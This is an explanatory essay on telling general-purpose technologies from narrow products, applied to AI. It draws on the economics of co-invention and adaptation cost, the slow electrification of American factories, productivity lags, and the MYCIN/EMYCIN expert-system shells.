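# How to Tell Whether an AI Capability Is a General-Purpose Technology or a Narrow Product

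## What makes a technology general-purpose, and what makes a product narrow

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. A narrow product is a system for one use that needs substantial new engineering to serve another. Economists took up the idea of general-purpose technologies in the early 1990s because whole eras of growth seemed to depend on a few inventions. People now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), often based on little more than one impressive result.

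A system's success in one domain is weak evidence that it will succeed in others with little extra work. A domain here is a field of use with its own data, tasks and standards, such as cancer treatment, chess or driving in one city. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on custom chips that could only generate and evaluate chess positions, but no one could have known this from how well it played. Better evidence is how much new data, engineering and testing each later domain required, and whether that amount fell from one domain to the next. Interpreting this evidence also requires some idea of why a technology would spread between domains at all.

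### Three criteria and a generic function

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, pictured the technologies of any period as a tree, with a few basic ones at the top and many product sectors below that buy them as inputs. In their account, the technologies at the top have three properties. They are pervasive, meaning that a wide range of sectors use them. They have an inherent potential for improvement, which shows up as falling prices or rising quality over decades. They also have "innovational complementarities", meaning that a better core technology raises the payoff to research in the sectors that use it, and research in those sectors raises the payoff to improving the core.

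Innovational complementarity is the least familiar of these properties, and it contributes most to making a technology general-purpose. Cheaper integrated circuits cut the cost of existing equipment, but they also made it worthwhile to design new products like the CT scanner, which has to process millions of pieces of information in a few seconds. Each such product gave chip makers another reason to improve their chips.

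On this account, one technology can serve so many buyers because it performs a generic function, a single operation that all of them need. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified this operation as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and later the electric motor, and as binary logic for electronics. Almost any electromechanical device turns an input into an output through a series of steps. A traditional watch turns the force of a spring into a display of the time, and a washing machine turns the pull of a motor into a sequence of valve openings and drum movements. A circuit of binary elements can in principle reproduce most of those steps.

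Hardly anyone could have listed these uses in advance. Sewing and polishing did not look like jobs for a rotating shaft, and few people would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. The first transistors went into hearing aids. A short list of early uses is therefore weak evidence of how far a generic function will spread. Where people look for new uses also depends heavily on how they name the function. For AI, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, propose prediction in the statistical sense, whose cost AI reduces. Someone who accepts that name will look wherever people now make forecasts or classifications.

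A generic function need not be the best way to do any particular job. Replacing gears with logic circuits, for example, often takes many more components and operations than the task requires. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg quote a 1975 electronics textbook by Blakeslee to explain why manufacturers did it anyway. Clock gears can have any size and any number of teeth, so no factory can mass-produce one standard gear. A digital clock instead slows its signal with a chain of identical circuits called flip-flops, each of which halves the rate, and the same flip-flop is used in computers and tape units. High volume and manufacturing experience then lower the price. A kilobit of memory cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent about twenty years later. At such prices, the savings from using a standard part outweigh the waste in adapting it.

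A general component can therefore be less technically efficient than a specialised one in every use and still take most of the market. For the same reason, comparing a general AI system with a specialist one on the task the specialist was built for is less informative than it seems, unless the comparison includes what each costs to build and adapt.

### Why supplier and users both do too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg built a formal model around the two-way link between a core technology and its users. Let *z* be the quality of the general-purpose technology, *w* its price, and *T* the level of a user sector's own technology. In personal computing, *z* would include the clock speed of the microprocessor and *T* the effective speed of the machine around it. The user sector chooses *T* to maximise

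π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*),

where π is its gross return and *C*(*T*) is the research spending that gets it to *T*. Innovational complementarity is the assumption that

∂²π / ∂*z* ∂*T* ≥ 0.

The better the core technology, the more the user gains from improving its own technology, so the user raises *T* when *z* rises. The supplier has a similar incentive. It earns a margin of *w* − *c* on each unit, where *c* is the unit cost, and a quality improvement adds more to its sales when users are more advanced. The supplier therefore raises *z* when *T* rises.

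The difficulty lies in the price. A supplier can recover its research costs only if *w* is above *c*, but any such price takes away part of the return on the user's own research, and the user does less of it. If *w* equals *c*, the user has the right incentive and the supplier earns nothing by improving. A supplier that could charge each user the full value of the technology would have the right incentive, and then the users would have none. The two economists prove that dealing at arm's length, with a price and no agreement about research, leads to a lower *z*, a lower *T* and a smaller set of user sectors than would be best for everyone together. (The proof assumes that a gain in quality is worth at least as much to the users jointly as to the supplier.)

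An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Let a supplier and one user spend *z* and *T* on research, and let the joint gain be 3 × ∛*z* × ∛*T*. Their best joint plan is to spend 1 each, for a gain of 3 and a surplus of 1. Now let each side keep half the gain and decide alone. If the user kept spending 1, the supplier would cut back to about 0.35. But the user also cuts back, which makes the supplier's research less valuable, and both keep cutting until each spends one-eighth and the surplus has halved.

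A further problem is that no sector counts the benefit to other sectors when it decides how much of the technology to buy or how much to invent. Each sector that buys it gives the supplier more reason to improve it, and all the others benefit. Large customers with demanding needs can overcome this problem. The US Defense Department did so for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s by assuring suppliers that it would buy components nobody could yet make, and the Bell System and IBM played a similar part. Slow early progress may therefore mean that a technology has little potential, or only that nobody has yet organised the demand for it.

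### Co-invention

The user's *T* stands for a lot of messy work, which economists call co-invention. Users must invent things themselves, such as new processes, products and job designs, before they benefit from a technology. Manufacturers, for example, got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their factories. Agrawal and colleagues trace the term "co-invention" to Bresnahan and Greenstein's 1996 study of large companies adopting client/server computing, in which many smaller machines draw on shared central ones.

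Co-invention costs vary widely between users. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American hospitals that adopted the same general kind of electronic medical records software. In cities with many health-IT workers, hospitals' costs tended to fall after several years. Hospitals without such a local pool still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption and had gained little benefit.

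Adoption depends on what users stand to gain as well as on what it costs them. A study of 86,879 US business establishments in 2000, which Agrawal and colleagues reinterpret, found that firms in large cities were more likely to adopt advanced internet applications, such as enterprise planning software. Those applications required expertise that is abundant in cities. Email and web browsing required almost none, and firms in smaller places were somewhat more likely to adopt them, presumably because cheap communication is worth more to a firm far from its customers. Low uptake of an AI system in some industry could likewise reflect expensive co-invention or a small benefit, and the adoption figure alone is not enough to tell which.

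### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

Wide use does not by itself make a technology general-purpose in the economists' sense. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use three inventions to distinguish general-purpose technologies from others in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*.

Nearly all work needs light, so the cheap incandescent bulb spread almost everywhere and made workplaces safer and more productive. Once every workplace had bulbs, the direct gain was complete. Output per hour stayed higher, but its growth rate returned to what it had been. As a hypothetical example, if better light made an hour of work 3 per cent more productive and took ten years to spread, growth would be about 0.3 percentage points faster for those ten years only.

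The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, raised productivity growth for longer than the bulb did. It saved energy directly and also led firms to invent other things, each of which brought gains that rose and then levelled off, as the bulb's had. Growth stayed higher because these gains overlapped and the core technology kept improving.

The compound microscope belongs to another class, the invention of a method of invention, which makes research itself more productive. Such a technology may have few direct users. Microscope makers sell to laboratories and clinics, not to "most of the economy", but more productive research can raise growth for as long as researchers keep making discoveries with the microscope.

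The classes overlap. Baily and colleagues concede that the light bulb spurred some further innovation, since demand for lighting led to central power stations. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) defines general-purpose technologies as often involving a new method of invention. That phrase goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches, who used it in 1957 to describe hybrid corn, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg noted how close his idea was to theirs. Hybrid corn was a way of breeding superior corn for particular localities. The breeding method could be used in different places, but a given variety of seed transferred much less well, so breeders had to do fresh work for each new region.

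### Adaptation cost

That new work is an example of adaptation cost, meaning the data, engineering, testing and approval needed to make an existing technology work in one more domain. Co-invention, by contrast, is what users do around the technology to make it worth using. In practice the two overlap, and accounts of real projects seldom separate them.

The cost of adapting a shared core to each domain strongly affects how many domains it must serve to break even. Suppose the core costs 100 to develop and a bespoke system for each domain costs 20. If adapting the core costs 2 per domain, the shared approach is more expensive for five domains (110 against 100) and cheaper from the sixth on (112 against 120). If adaptation costs 18, the core saves only 2 per domain and needs fifty domains to break even. The break-even point is the cost of the core divided by the saving per domain. A core that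 has reached six domains at 18 each is clearly adaptable, but it has recovered only 12 of the 100 spent on developing it.

The cost of adaptation is fixed in those sums, but it rarely is in practice. In the last two columns of the table, it changes as the number of domains grows.

| Domains served | Bespoke, 20 each | Core plus 2 each | Core plus 18 each | Core plus 18, falling 10% each time | Core plus 2, rising by 2 each time |
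|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 102 | 118 | 118 | 102 |
| 6 | 120 | 112 | 208 | 184 | 142 |
| 12 | 240 | 124 | 316 | 229 | 256 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 279 | 2,650 |

If adapting the core costs 18 for the first domain and a tenth less for each new one, the core becomes cheaper overall than bespoke systems at the twelfth domain. If the cost stayed at 18, it would only break even at the fiftieth. If adaptation instead starts at 2 and rises by 2 each time, the core never becomes cheaper overall. Even a firm that returned to bespoke systems once adaptation became more expensive would end up 10 worse off than if it had never built the core. Yet after one domain, this second technology looks far better than the first, because adaptation has cost 2 rather than 18.

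Adaptation costs fall from one domain to the next when the core improves, when engineers can reuse their tools, or when data from one domain helps in the next. They rise when developers start with the easy domains and later reach ones with scarce data or strict regulators. One transfer is enough to measure the adaptation cost, but measuring the trend requires several, preferably including some to domains that nobody picked for being easy.

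The figures also leave out who pays for the core. Once someone has built it, a new user compares only the 2 or the 18 with the 20 and would adapt it in either case. But the owner wants to recover the 100 and so charges more than the unit cost, which is the source of the problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

### General in which sense, and at which level

A technology's economic generality depends on how many sectors adopt it and build on it, whereas general intelligence is a property of a system. An electric motor has high economic generality but no intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades the generality of AI systems by the breadth of tasks they have mastered. It takes its five degrees from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who had objected to an earlier scheme that classed systems as simply narrow or general. A system at the top degree can do every human cognitive task.

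*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The term is easily confused with "general-purpose technology", but it describes what the systems can do, not how many industries have reorganised around them. Breadth should make a system easier to adapt, since one that already handles law and chemistry needs less new engineering to enter either field. But breadth does not guarantee wide use, because a system may still be too expensive or unreliable for a given trade, or lack a regulator's approval.

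It also matters whether the thing said to be general is a method, a trained system or a finished product. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) describes a shift toward more general methods. Early AI programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen, and after an impasse in the 1980s researchers turned increasingly to algorithms that apply to whole classes of mathematically defined tasks. The paper explains that these algorithms are general in that they are not tied to particular examples. However, someone still has to put each new problem into the required form.

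Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a trained system and a product with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. *AI as Normal Technology* also treats methods and products as separate stages, followed by early adoption and wider adaptation, and stresses the large gap between models and useful products. Generality at one stage does not automatically carry over to the next. Hundreds of companies may use the same method to build hundreds of products that each work only in their own niche, as happened with hybrid corn.

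The strongest candidate for a general trained system in current AI is the foundation model, which is trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) and warned that every adapted version inherits the defects of the original. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) argues that these models require so many resources that developers must reuse them repeatedly to justify the expense.

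Fine-tuning is one way to adapt such a model. It means further training on a smaller set of data from the new domain. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Each tuned copy costs money to make and maintain. Zero-shot use means performing a task, or working in a place, without any training specific to it. With a language model, a user may only have to describe the task in words, and *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes that the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, then need no change. This can eliminate the training part of the adaptation cost, but there is still the cost of testing whether the answers are good enough for the domain and of getting any approval.

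### Is the label too loose?

Economic historians have doubted that "general-purpose technology" describes a real class of things. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, take the work of Alexander Field as representative. Field pointed out that the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose, since it has many uses, but contributed next to nothing to productivity, while the cotton gin did a single job and arguably had large effects. He also complained that economists get the history wrong, for instance by crediting the dynamo with commercial electric power when the critical innovation was the steam turbine. These objections reflect a suspicion that scholars apply the term in hindsight to whatever turned out to matter.

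Bekar and colleagues reply with six characteristics instead of three, including complementarities with the technologies that support the candidate and with those it enables, a wide array of applications, crude beginnings, and the absence of close substitutes. The pen doesn't qualify because a pencil can usually replace it. They accept that generality is a matter of degree and that borderline cases will always exist. But they note that economists find terms such as "monopoly" and "oligopoly" useful even though real markets vary continuously. On the dynamo, they answer that the technology is electricity, an evolving body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, to which many devices contributed, rather than any single device.

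They also refuse to define general-purpose technologies by their effects on the whole economy, which answers much of the objection that the label depends on hindsight. Lasers meet their criteria, with uses from astronomy to shop checkouts, even though they fitted into existing arrangements and caused no great upheaval. A definition that required a large and prolonged effect on growth would exclude lasers, and no one could use it to identify a general-purpose technology until the growth figures were available.

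Two parts of the reply are disputed. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the test of close substitutes because almost every technology on the usual lists has had some. In the 1930s, for example, gas and electricity companies competed hard for the British household market. Innovational complementarity is a better reason to exclude the pen, since a superior felt tip does not make anyone else's research more productive. The other disputed part is the generic function. Bekar and colleagues side with the historians who deny that rotary motion was the steam engine's contribution, since early engines produced a back-and-forth motion and one could as well say that steam supplied power in any location. They leave the generic function out of their criteria to avoid such arguments.

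The problem of timing is harder to solve. Bekar and colleagues hold that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that it became one at no definite moment. Some technologies show their potential early and then stall. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics, but nobody had made them efficient enough to spread. Other technologies, such as the computer and the internet, began with specific uses and spread further than people expected. Cave and colleagues add that technologies can also move back towards specialisation. Computing has alternated between periods of general-purpose designs and periods of specialised ones, which returned as competition among users made small advantages in a single feature worth paying for.

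## Electric motors and computers: why the gains took decades

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883. In 1899 motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the power capacity driving factory machinery, and factory productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), where he used it to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. For most of those forty years, anyone who looked only at national figures could have wrongly concluded that electricity did little for productivity.

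### From one shaft to many motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change largely from engineering journals of the time. In a typical factory of the 1870s, one steam engine or water wheel turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning it took a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken line shaft could stop the whole factory.

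The first motors simply replaced the engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, power from a dam upriver ran two motors in the basement, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Small workshops had the most to gain because a small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and a large one as little as 1.5, while a motor's efficiency hardly depended on its size. A printer who needed ten horsepower could save money by buying electricity from a large station. A big mill with a good engine usually could not, unless electricity gave it access to distant water power.

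In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. A group could stop when nobody needed it, and its shaft could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout in which driving the machines by belt would have been very awkward.

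Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, other things being equal. But the fuel or electricity for driving machinery made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was 0.75 per cent of those costs.

The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved forward through the plant instead of back and forth between rows. Clearing the ceiling made room for travelling cranes and let better light reach the work. Machines no longer slowed down when a belt slipped. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright add that factories could now be lighter, single-storey buildings, since walls no longer had to support the overhead shafting. The superintendent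 of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told engineers in 1901 that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had used several times as much power.

Not every firm went through these stages in order. Some probably went straight from steam to unit drive, and all the systems were in use at the same time for decades. But the national figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* show a clear sequence.

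| Year | Steam engines' share of factory drive | Electric motors' share | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors passed 80 per cent of factory power capacity only in the 1930s, and capacity shares overstate how much work the motors did. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak load.

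Output per hour grew by about 1.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.6 per cent a year in the following decade. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. They also found that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more. But they attribute only part of the surge to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers new reasons to economise on labour just as Ford's assembly methods were spreading, so electricity's contribution is hard to separate from these changes.

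### What held the factories back

Much of the delay came from old factories that were still worth running. Suppose an old factory costs 90 a year to run, while a new electric one costs 70 to run plus 30 a year for the building and machines. A new factory of the old type would cost 120 a year, including the same 30 for building and machines, so a newcomer chooses the electric one at 100. An owner who already has an old factory keeps it, because running it costs only 90. Electrification therefore depended on factories wearing out or industry expanding, and David and Wright attribute much of its acceleration to the strong investment of the 1920s. One Maine shoe factory was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

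Cheap electricity also arrived late. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, so a firm that wanted motors often had to buy a power plant as well. Large steam turbines and long-distance transmission then made power from central stations much cheaper, and David and Wright date the substantial fall in real electricity rates to after 1914–17. By 1919 purchased power drove 57 per cent of motor capacity. Small manufacturers, many of whom had rented shaft power along with their floor space, could now electrify without building a power plant.

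Few manufacturers knew how to apply motors well. The Detroit Edison Company saw this as an obstacle to selling electricity, and in 1905 it offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. As late as 1926, even a General Electric engineer thought it was difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

Redesign, a case of co-invention, was the slowest part. Toolmakers fitted their machines with pulleys because they expected belts to drive them. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as a trend. Factory owners also had to see electricity differently. In the early 1890s most saw it as a way to bring power to the factory. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged them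 to use it to distribute power inside the building, and many of them only later began to ask how they would arrange the work if shafts did not matter.

These causes reinforced one another. Lathe makers had little reason to design around a motor while most buyers had line shafts, and buyers gained less from unit drive while the available lathes were built for belts. This is the two-way link in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

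### Steam, computing and the Solow paradox

Steam and computing also took decades to affect the productivity figures. The dates below are approximate and depend on which event counts as the invention.

| Technology | Invention | Wide use | Clear gain in productivity figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's improved engine, patented in 1769 | Half of US factory power by 1869 | Britain, mainly after 1850 |
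| Electricity | Practical lamp and first power stations, 1879–82 | Half of US factory power by 1919 | US manufacturing, 1919–29 |
| Computing | Electronic computers in the 1940s, microprocessor about 1970 | Half of US workers by the late 1990s | United States, about 1995–2004 |

Steam and electricity had similar delays, but the causes were different. American factories that changed from water to steam kept their shafts and belts, and Devine found none of the reorganisation that came with electricity. Manufacturers chose steam because it was available away from rivers and in dry seasons, or because it cost less. Steam's slow start had more to do with its engines, which burned a lot of coal until high-pressure designs spread in the mid-nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam contributed very little to British growth before 1830. A long delay can therefore mean that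 users are still reorganising around the technology, or that the core technology is not yet good enough.

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. David answered by comparing computers with electrification. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the bulb. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's article, notes that the practical lamp and the first central power stations were about 20 years old in 1900, as Intel's memory chip and the microprocessor were in 1990.

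The parallel depends on dating computing from about 1970. If we date it from the electronic computers of the 1940s, computing was more than 40 years old by 1990, and electricity was already transforming factories at that age. The later date is a choice, though a defensible one, because the microprocessor put computing within reach of ordinary firms. The analogy also shows only that large gains can follow a slow start. Computing's gains did come, and US labour productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to nearly 3 per cent a year, but it fell back after about 2004. Electrification's surge, by contrast, began a period of high growth that David and Wright extend into the 1970s.

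### Have the lags become shorter?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examines 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average.

They inferred the adoption dates from how each country's usage grew over time. In their model, use of a technology grows fast just after it arrives and then more slowly, so a country where use is still growing fast must have started recently. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), estimates that the United States adopted steam and motor merchant ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. About a third of the estimates were too implausible or imprecise to use, often because the records were noisy or began long after adoption.

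The draft also reports that a technology invented ten years later reached countries after a lag that was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started well before digital technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies and put the average lag at 41 years. Electricity took 49 years on average, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation mobile networks 2. The trend has large exceptions, including solar power at 56 years and electric cars at 37.

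Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the data. Fourth-generation networks entered commercial use in 2009 and the records end in 2023, so nobody could have observed a lag of 40 years. The average therefore leaves out countries that will adopt late. The measure also counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use the network. In addition, these networks arrived in places that already had phones and masts.

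More importantly, these lags measure when economies first adopt a technology, not how intensively they use it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. A firm can get an internet connection in a day and still need years to reorganise its purchasing around it. Shorter adoption lags are therefore weak evidence that productivity gains will also come sooner.

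### Evidence that co-invention causes the delay

The factory history fits the idea that the gains came late because users first had to invent new ways of using the technology. But motors and power stations were improving at the same time, which could also explain the delay. A better test would be to compare users who have the same technology but differ in how easily they can reorganise around it.

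The spread of the internet comes close, because city firms, which had more expertise nearby, led in adopting advanced applications but not email and browsing. The data came from *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein's census of commercial internet use, which covered 86,879 American business establishments with at least 100 employees. Their 2003 paper, *How did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?*, found that both parts of this pattern held after allowing for industry.

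Two findings weaken the inference. The San Francisco Fed's *City or Country* (2004) attributes much of the cities' lead to the concentration of internet-intensive industries there. Agrawal and colleagues re-examined the results and found a consistent city lead only for advanced applications used inside a single establishment. Advanced applications that connected establishments also required expertise, but city firms had no consistent lead in them, probably because remote firms benefited more, which offset their higher costs. The census also records only who had adopted by one date, so it doesn't directly measure how long the benefits took to appear.

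The hospital study by Dranove and co-authors (2014), in which savings depended on the local supply of health-IT workers, does follow costs over time. If immature software had been the only problem, hospitals everywhere should have started to benefit at about the same time, but they did not. Larger hospitals also gained more, as one would expect if inventing new procedures takes staff and money. Hospitals in technology centres may also be better managed, which could explain part of their savings. Still, this is the more direct evidence of the two, because it links the delay before gains appear to the local supply of people who can do the co-invention.

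### The productivity J-curve

Co-invention can also make measured productivity fall before it rises. Agrawal and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found this pattern, called the productivity J-curve, in data on firms' IT investment. Their evidence suggests that the early fall comes from spending on intangible assets, such as new processes and training.

In a made-up example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesigning its processes. The ten then return to production, and the new process raises the firm's output to 108 units a year.

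| Year | Measured output per worker, redesign succeeds | The same, counting the new process | Measured output per worker, redesign fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 onwards | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

In the first two years, the statistics count the ten workers as an input but do not count the new process they are making as output. Counting their work as output worth ten units a year would remove the dip. From the third year, the statistics overstate the improvement, because the process now helps to produce goods but they do not count it as capital. If interest and wear on the process are worth 5 units a year, true input is 105 and the real improvement is about 3 per cent instead of 8. The firm gave up 20 units of goods during the redesign and gains 8 a year afterwards, so it takes two and a half years to recover the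 loss.

In the last column, the firm makes the same effort but gains nothing. Its figures for the first two years are identical to those in the successful case, so nobody could use measured productivity to tell the two cases apart before the third year. For a whole economy, this period of uncertainty may last decades because firms start at different times and some have to wait for their old plant to wear out.

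This makes slow early gains nearly useless for judging whether a technology is general-purpose. Suppose that 20 per cent of much-discussed technologies are general-purpose, and that 90 per cent of those show little gain in their first twenty years, compared with 95 per cent of the rest. Twenty slow years would then reduce the chance that a technology is general-purpose from 20 per cent to 19. For the same reason, a dip is weak evidence that a technology is general-purpose, since a firm that is wasting its money also has one. Bad years can't refute the claim that "the gains are coming" unless its supporters say what would count against it.

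### What an observer in 1900 could have seen

In 1900, observers could already see the same kind of motor driving printing presses, looms and bolt-making machines. Using it in another trade often took little more than a belt and a pulley, so the cost of adaptation was visibly low. That alone, however, offered only the modest savings of replacing a steam engine. The core technology was also improving quickly. Practical direct-current motors above one horsepower dated from 1885, Westinghouse had sold simpler alternating-current motors since 1892, and large-scale generation at Niagara Falls had begun in 1895.

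Electricity's 5 per cent share of factory drive was also a poor guide to how widely it had spread. By Devine's figures, total US generating capacity in 1899 was 1,920 megawatts, of which factories owned 190. The rest belonged to electric utilities and to businesses such as railways and mines.

The most useful evidence came from the few users who had already reorganised. The Dunnel cotton works in Rhode Island reported in 1895 that electric drive had raised production by more than 25 per cent. In 1899 the chief electrician of the US Government Printing Office reported 15 per cent more output from its pressroom. In a test with all 13 presses running, individual motors had saved only 12 per cent of the power, and power was a minor cost. The gain in output was therefore worth many times more than the power saving for which most customers had bought motors. A sales engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler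 Electric Company said in 1901 that customers who had installed motors to cut their coal bills were finding other savings that nobody had promised them.

If the technology had been a narrow product, the first firms to finish redesigning around it would have gained no more than the saving its sellers advertised. This comparison does not require waiting for the average firm, which in 1900 had not begun to redesign.

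The reports are far from ideal evidence because they come from engineers' meetings, where satisfied users and equipment makers were likely to speak, and nobody counted the firms that had tried motors and regretted it. The Printing Office's report is more persuasive than most because the office was a buyer, though its electrician was hardly neutral. In the 1890s, most engineers still advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines. But their main objection was the cost of the extra motor capacity. Cheaper motors could reduce that cost, and the objection did not contradict the reported gains in output.

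None of this would have shown the observer when the gains would arrive. Spaulding wrote in 1891 that a printing house could already run every press from its own motor, without a shaft or belt, and within a few years the Government Printing Office was doing so. This arrangement, called unit drive, became the most common way of driving factory machinery only after the First World War. An observer who studied those presses in 1899 could have judged the technology correctly and still expected the gains twenty years too soon.

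## Expert systems and IBM Watson: a reusable engine that needed new knowledge for every field

An electric motor could move from a loom to a printing press with little more than a belt and a pulley. In the 1970s, computer scientists at Stanford University hoped to move a program that advised on infections to other fields almost as easily, by replacing its medical rules. The program was an expert system, which applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow set of problems. The program itself was easy to move, but writing the new rules was slow, and people had to start again for every field. About forty years later, IBM had much the same trouble when it tried to turn Watson, its quiz-show champion, into an adviser on cancer.

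### Rules and an inference engine

Rule-based expert systems have two parts. The knowledge base holds rules about the field, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The inference engine is the program that chooses which rules to try and which questions to ask the user. Stanford's MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating serious bacterial infections, kept the two separate, so in principle anyone could change the rules without changing the engine.

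Bill van Melle, a Stanford student, began to test this in the autumn of 1974. If MYCIN was as general as its makers claimed, he reasoned, it should work in another field once someone had swapped its medical rules for rules about that field. As *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts, he picked the horn circuit of a car, because it was simple and he had a 1975 Pontiac service manual full of diagnostic steps. Two of his fifteen rules, slightly simplified, were:

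- If the horn does not work, the relay clicks when someone presses the button, and a test lamp on the relay's green-wire terminal stays dark, then replace the relay.
- If the horn does not work, the relay does not click, and a test lamp on the black-wire terminal lights up, then there is a break between that terminal and ground.

The engine starts from its goal, a diagnosis, and works backwards to the facts it needs. It takes the rule about replacing the relay and asks the mechanic whether the horn works. If the answer is no, it asks whether the relay clicks. If the relay doesn't click, the rule fails, so the engine drops it without asking about the green wire and moves on to the rule about a break. It already has two of the three facts for that rule and asks only about the lamp on the black wire. If another rule could have supplied a missing fact, the engine would have tried that rule before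 asking anyone. The procedure doesn't depend on the subject, so with rules about blood tests, the same steps would lead to a diagnosis of a patient.

Diagnosing faults in a car horn needed little of MYCIN's machinery, which could weigh uncertain evidence. But the engine worked with the new rules, except in a few places where the programmers had written medical assumptions into the code, for instance by using "organism" to mean "cause". The Stanford group generalised the engine, added tools for writing new rules, and named the result EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN". Engines without rules became known as shells.

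### What EMYCIN left for its users to do

SACON was the first big test of EMYCIN outside medicine. It advised engineers on how to set up a complicated program that simulates stresses in structures such as aircraft wings. Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that the engine needed no significant reprogramming. Its remaining medical bias was mostly in the wording of its questions and advice.

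The rules, however, had to be written for each field. An expert spent about two months working out what SACON should do and formulating its 170 rules, and implementing and testing them took about another two months. In total, the work took roughly four hours a rule. CLOT, a later system that diagnosed bleeding disorders, took three days and about 60 person-hours for some 60 rules, or one hour a rule.

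In 1980, only some of this apparent steep fall in adaptation effort, the kind hoped for in a general-purpose technology, was real. That part occurred because EMYCIN had improved between the two projects. Its users could now type rules in shorthand, and the program checked new rules for conflicts with old ones. But CLOT was only a prototype, built on medical knowledge from a third-year medical student that no specialist had refined. Bennett and Engelmore guessed that the detailed work would go faster with the outline in place, but they had not yet had a chance to test this.

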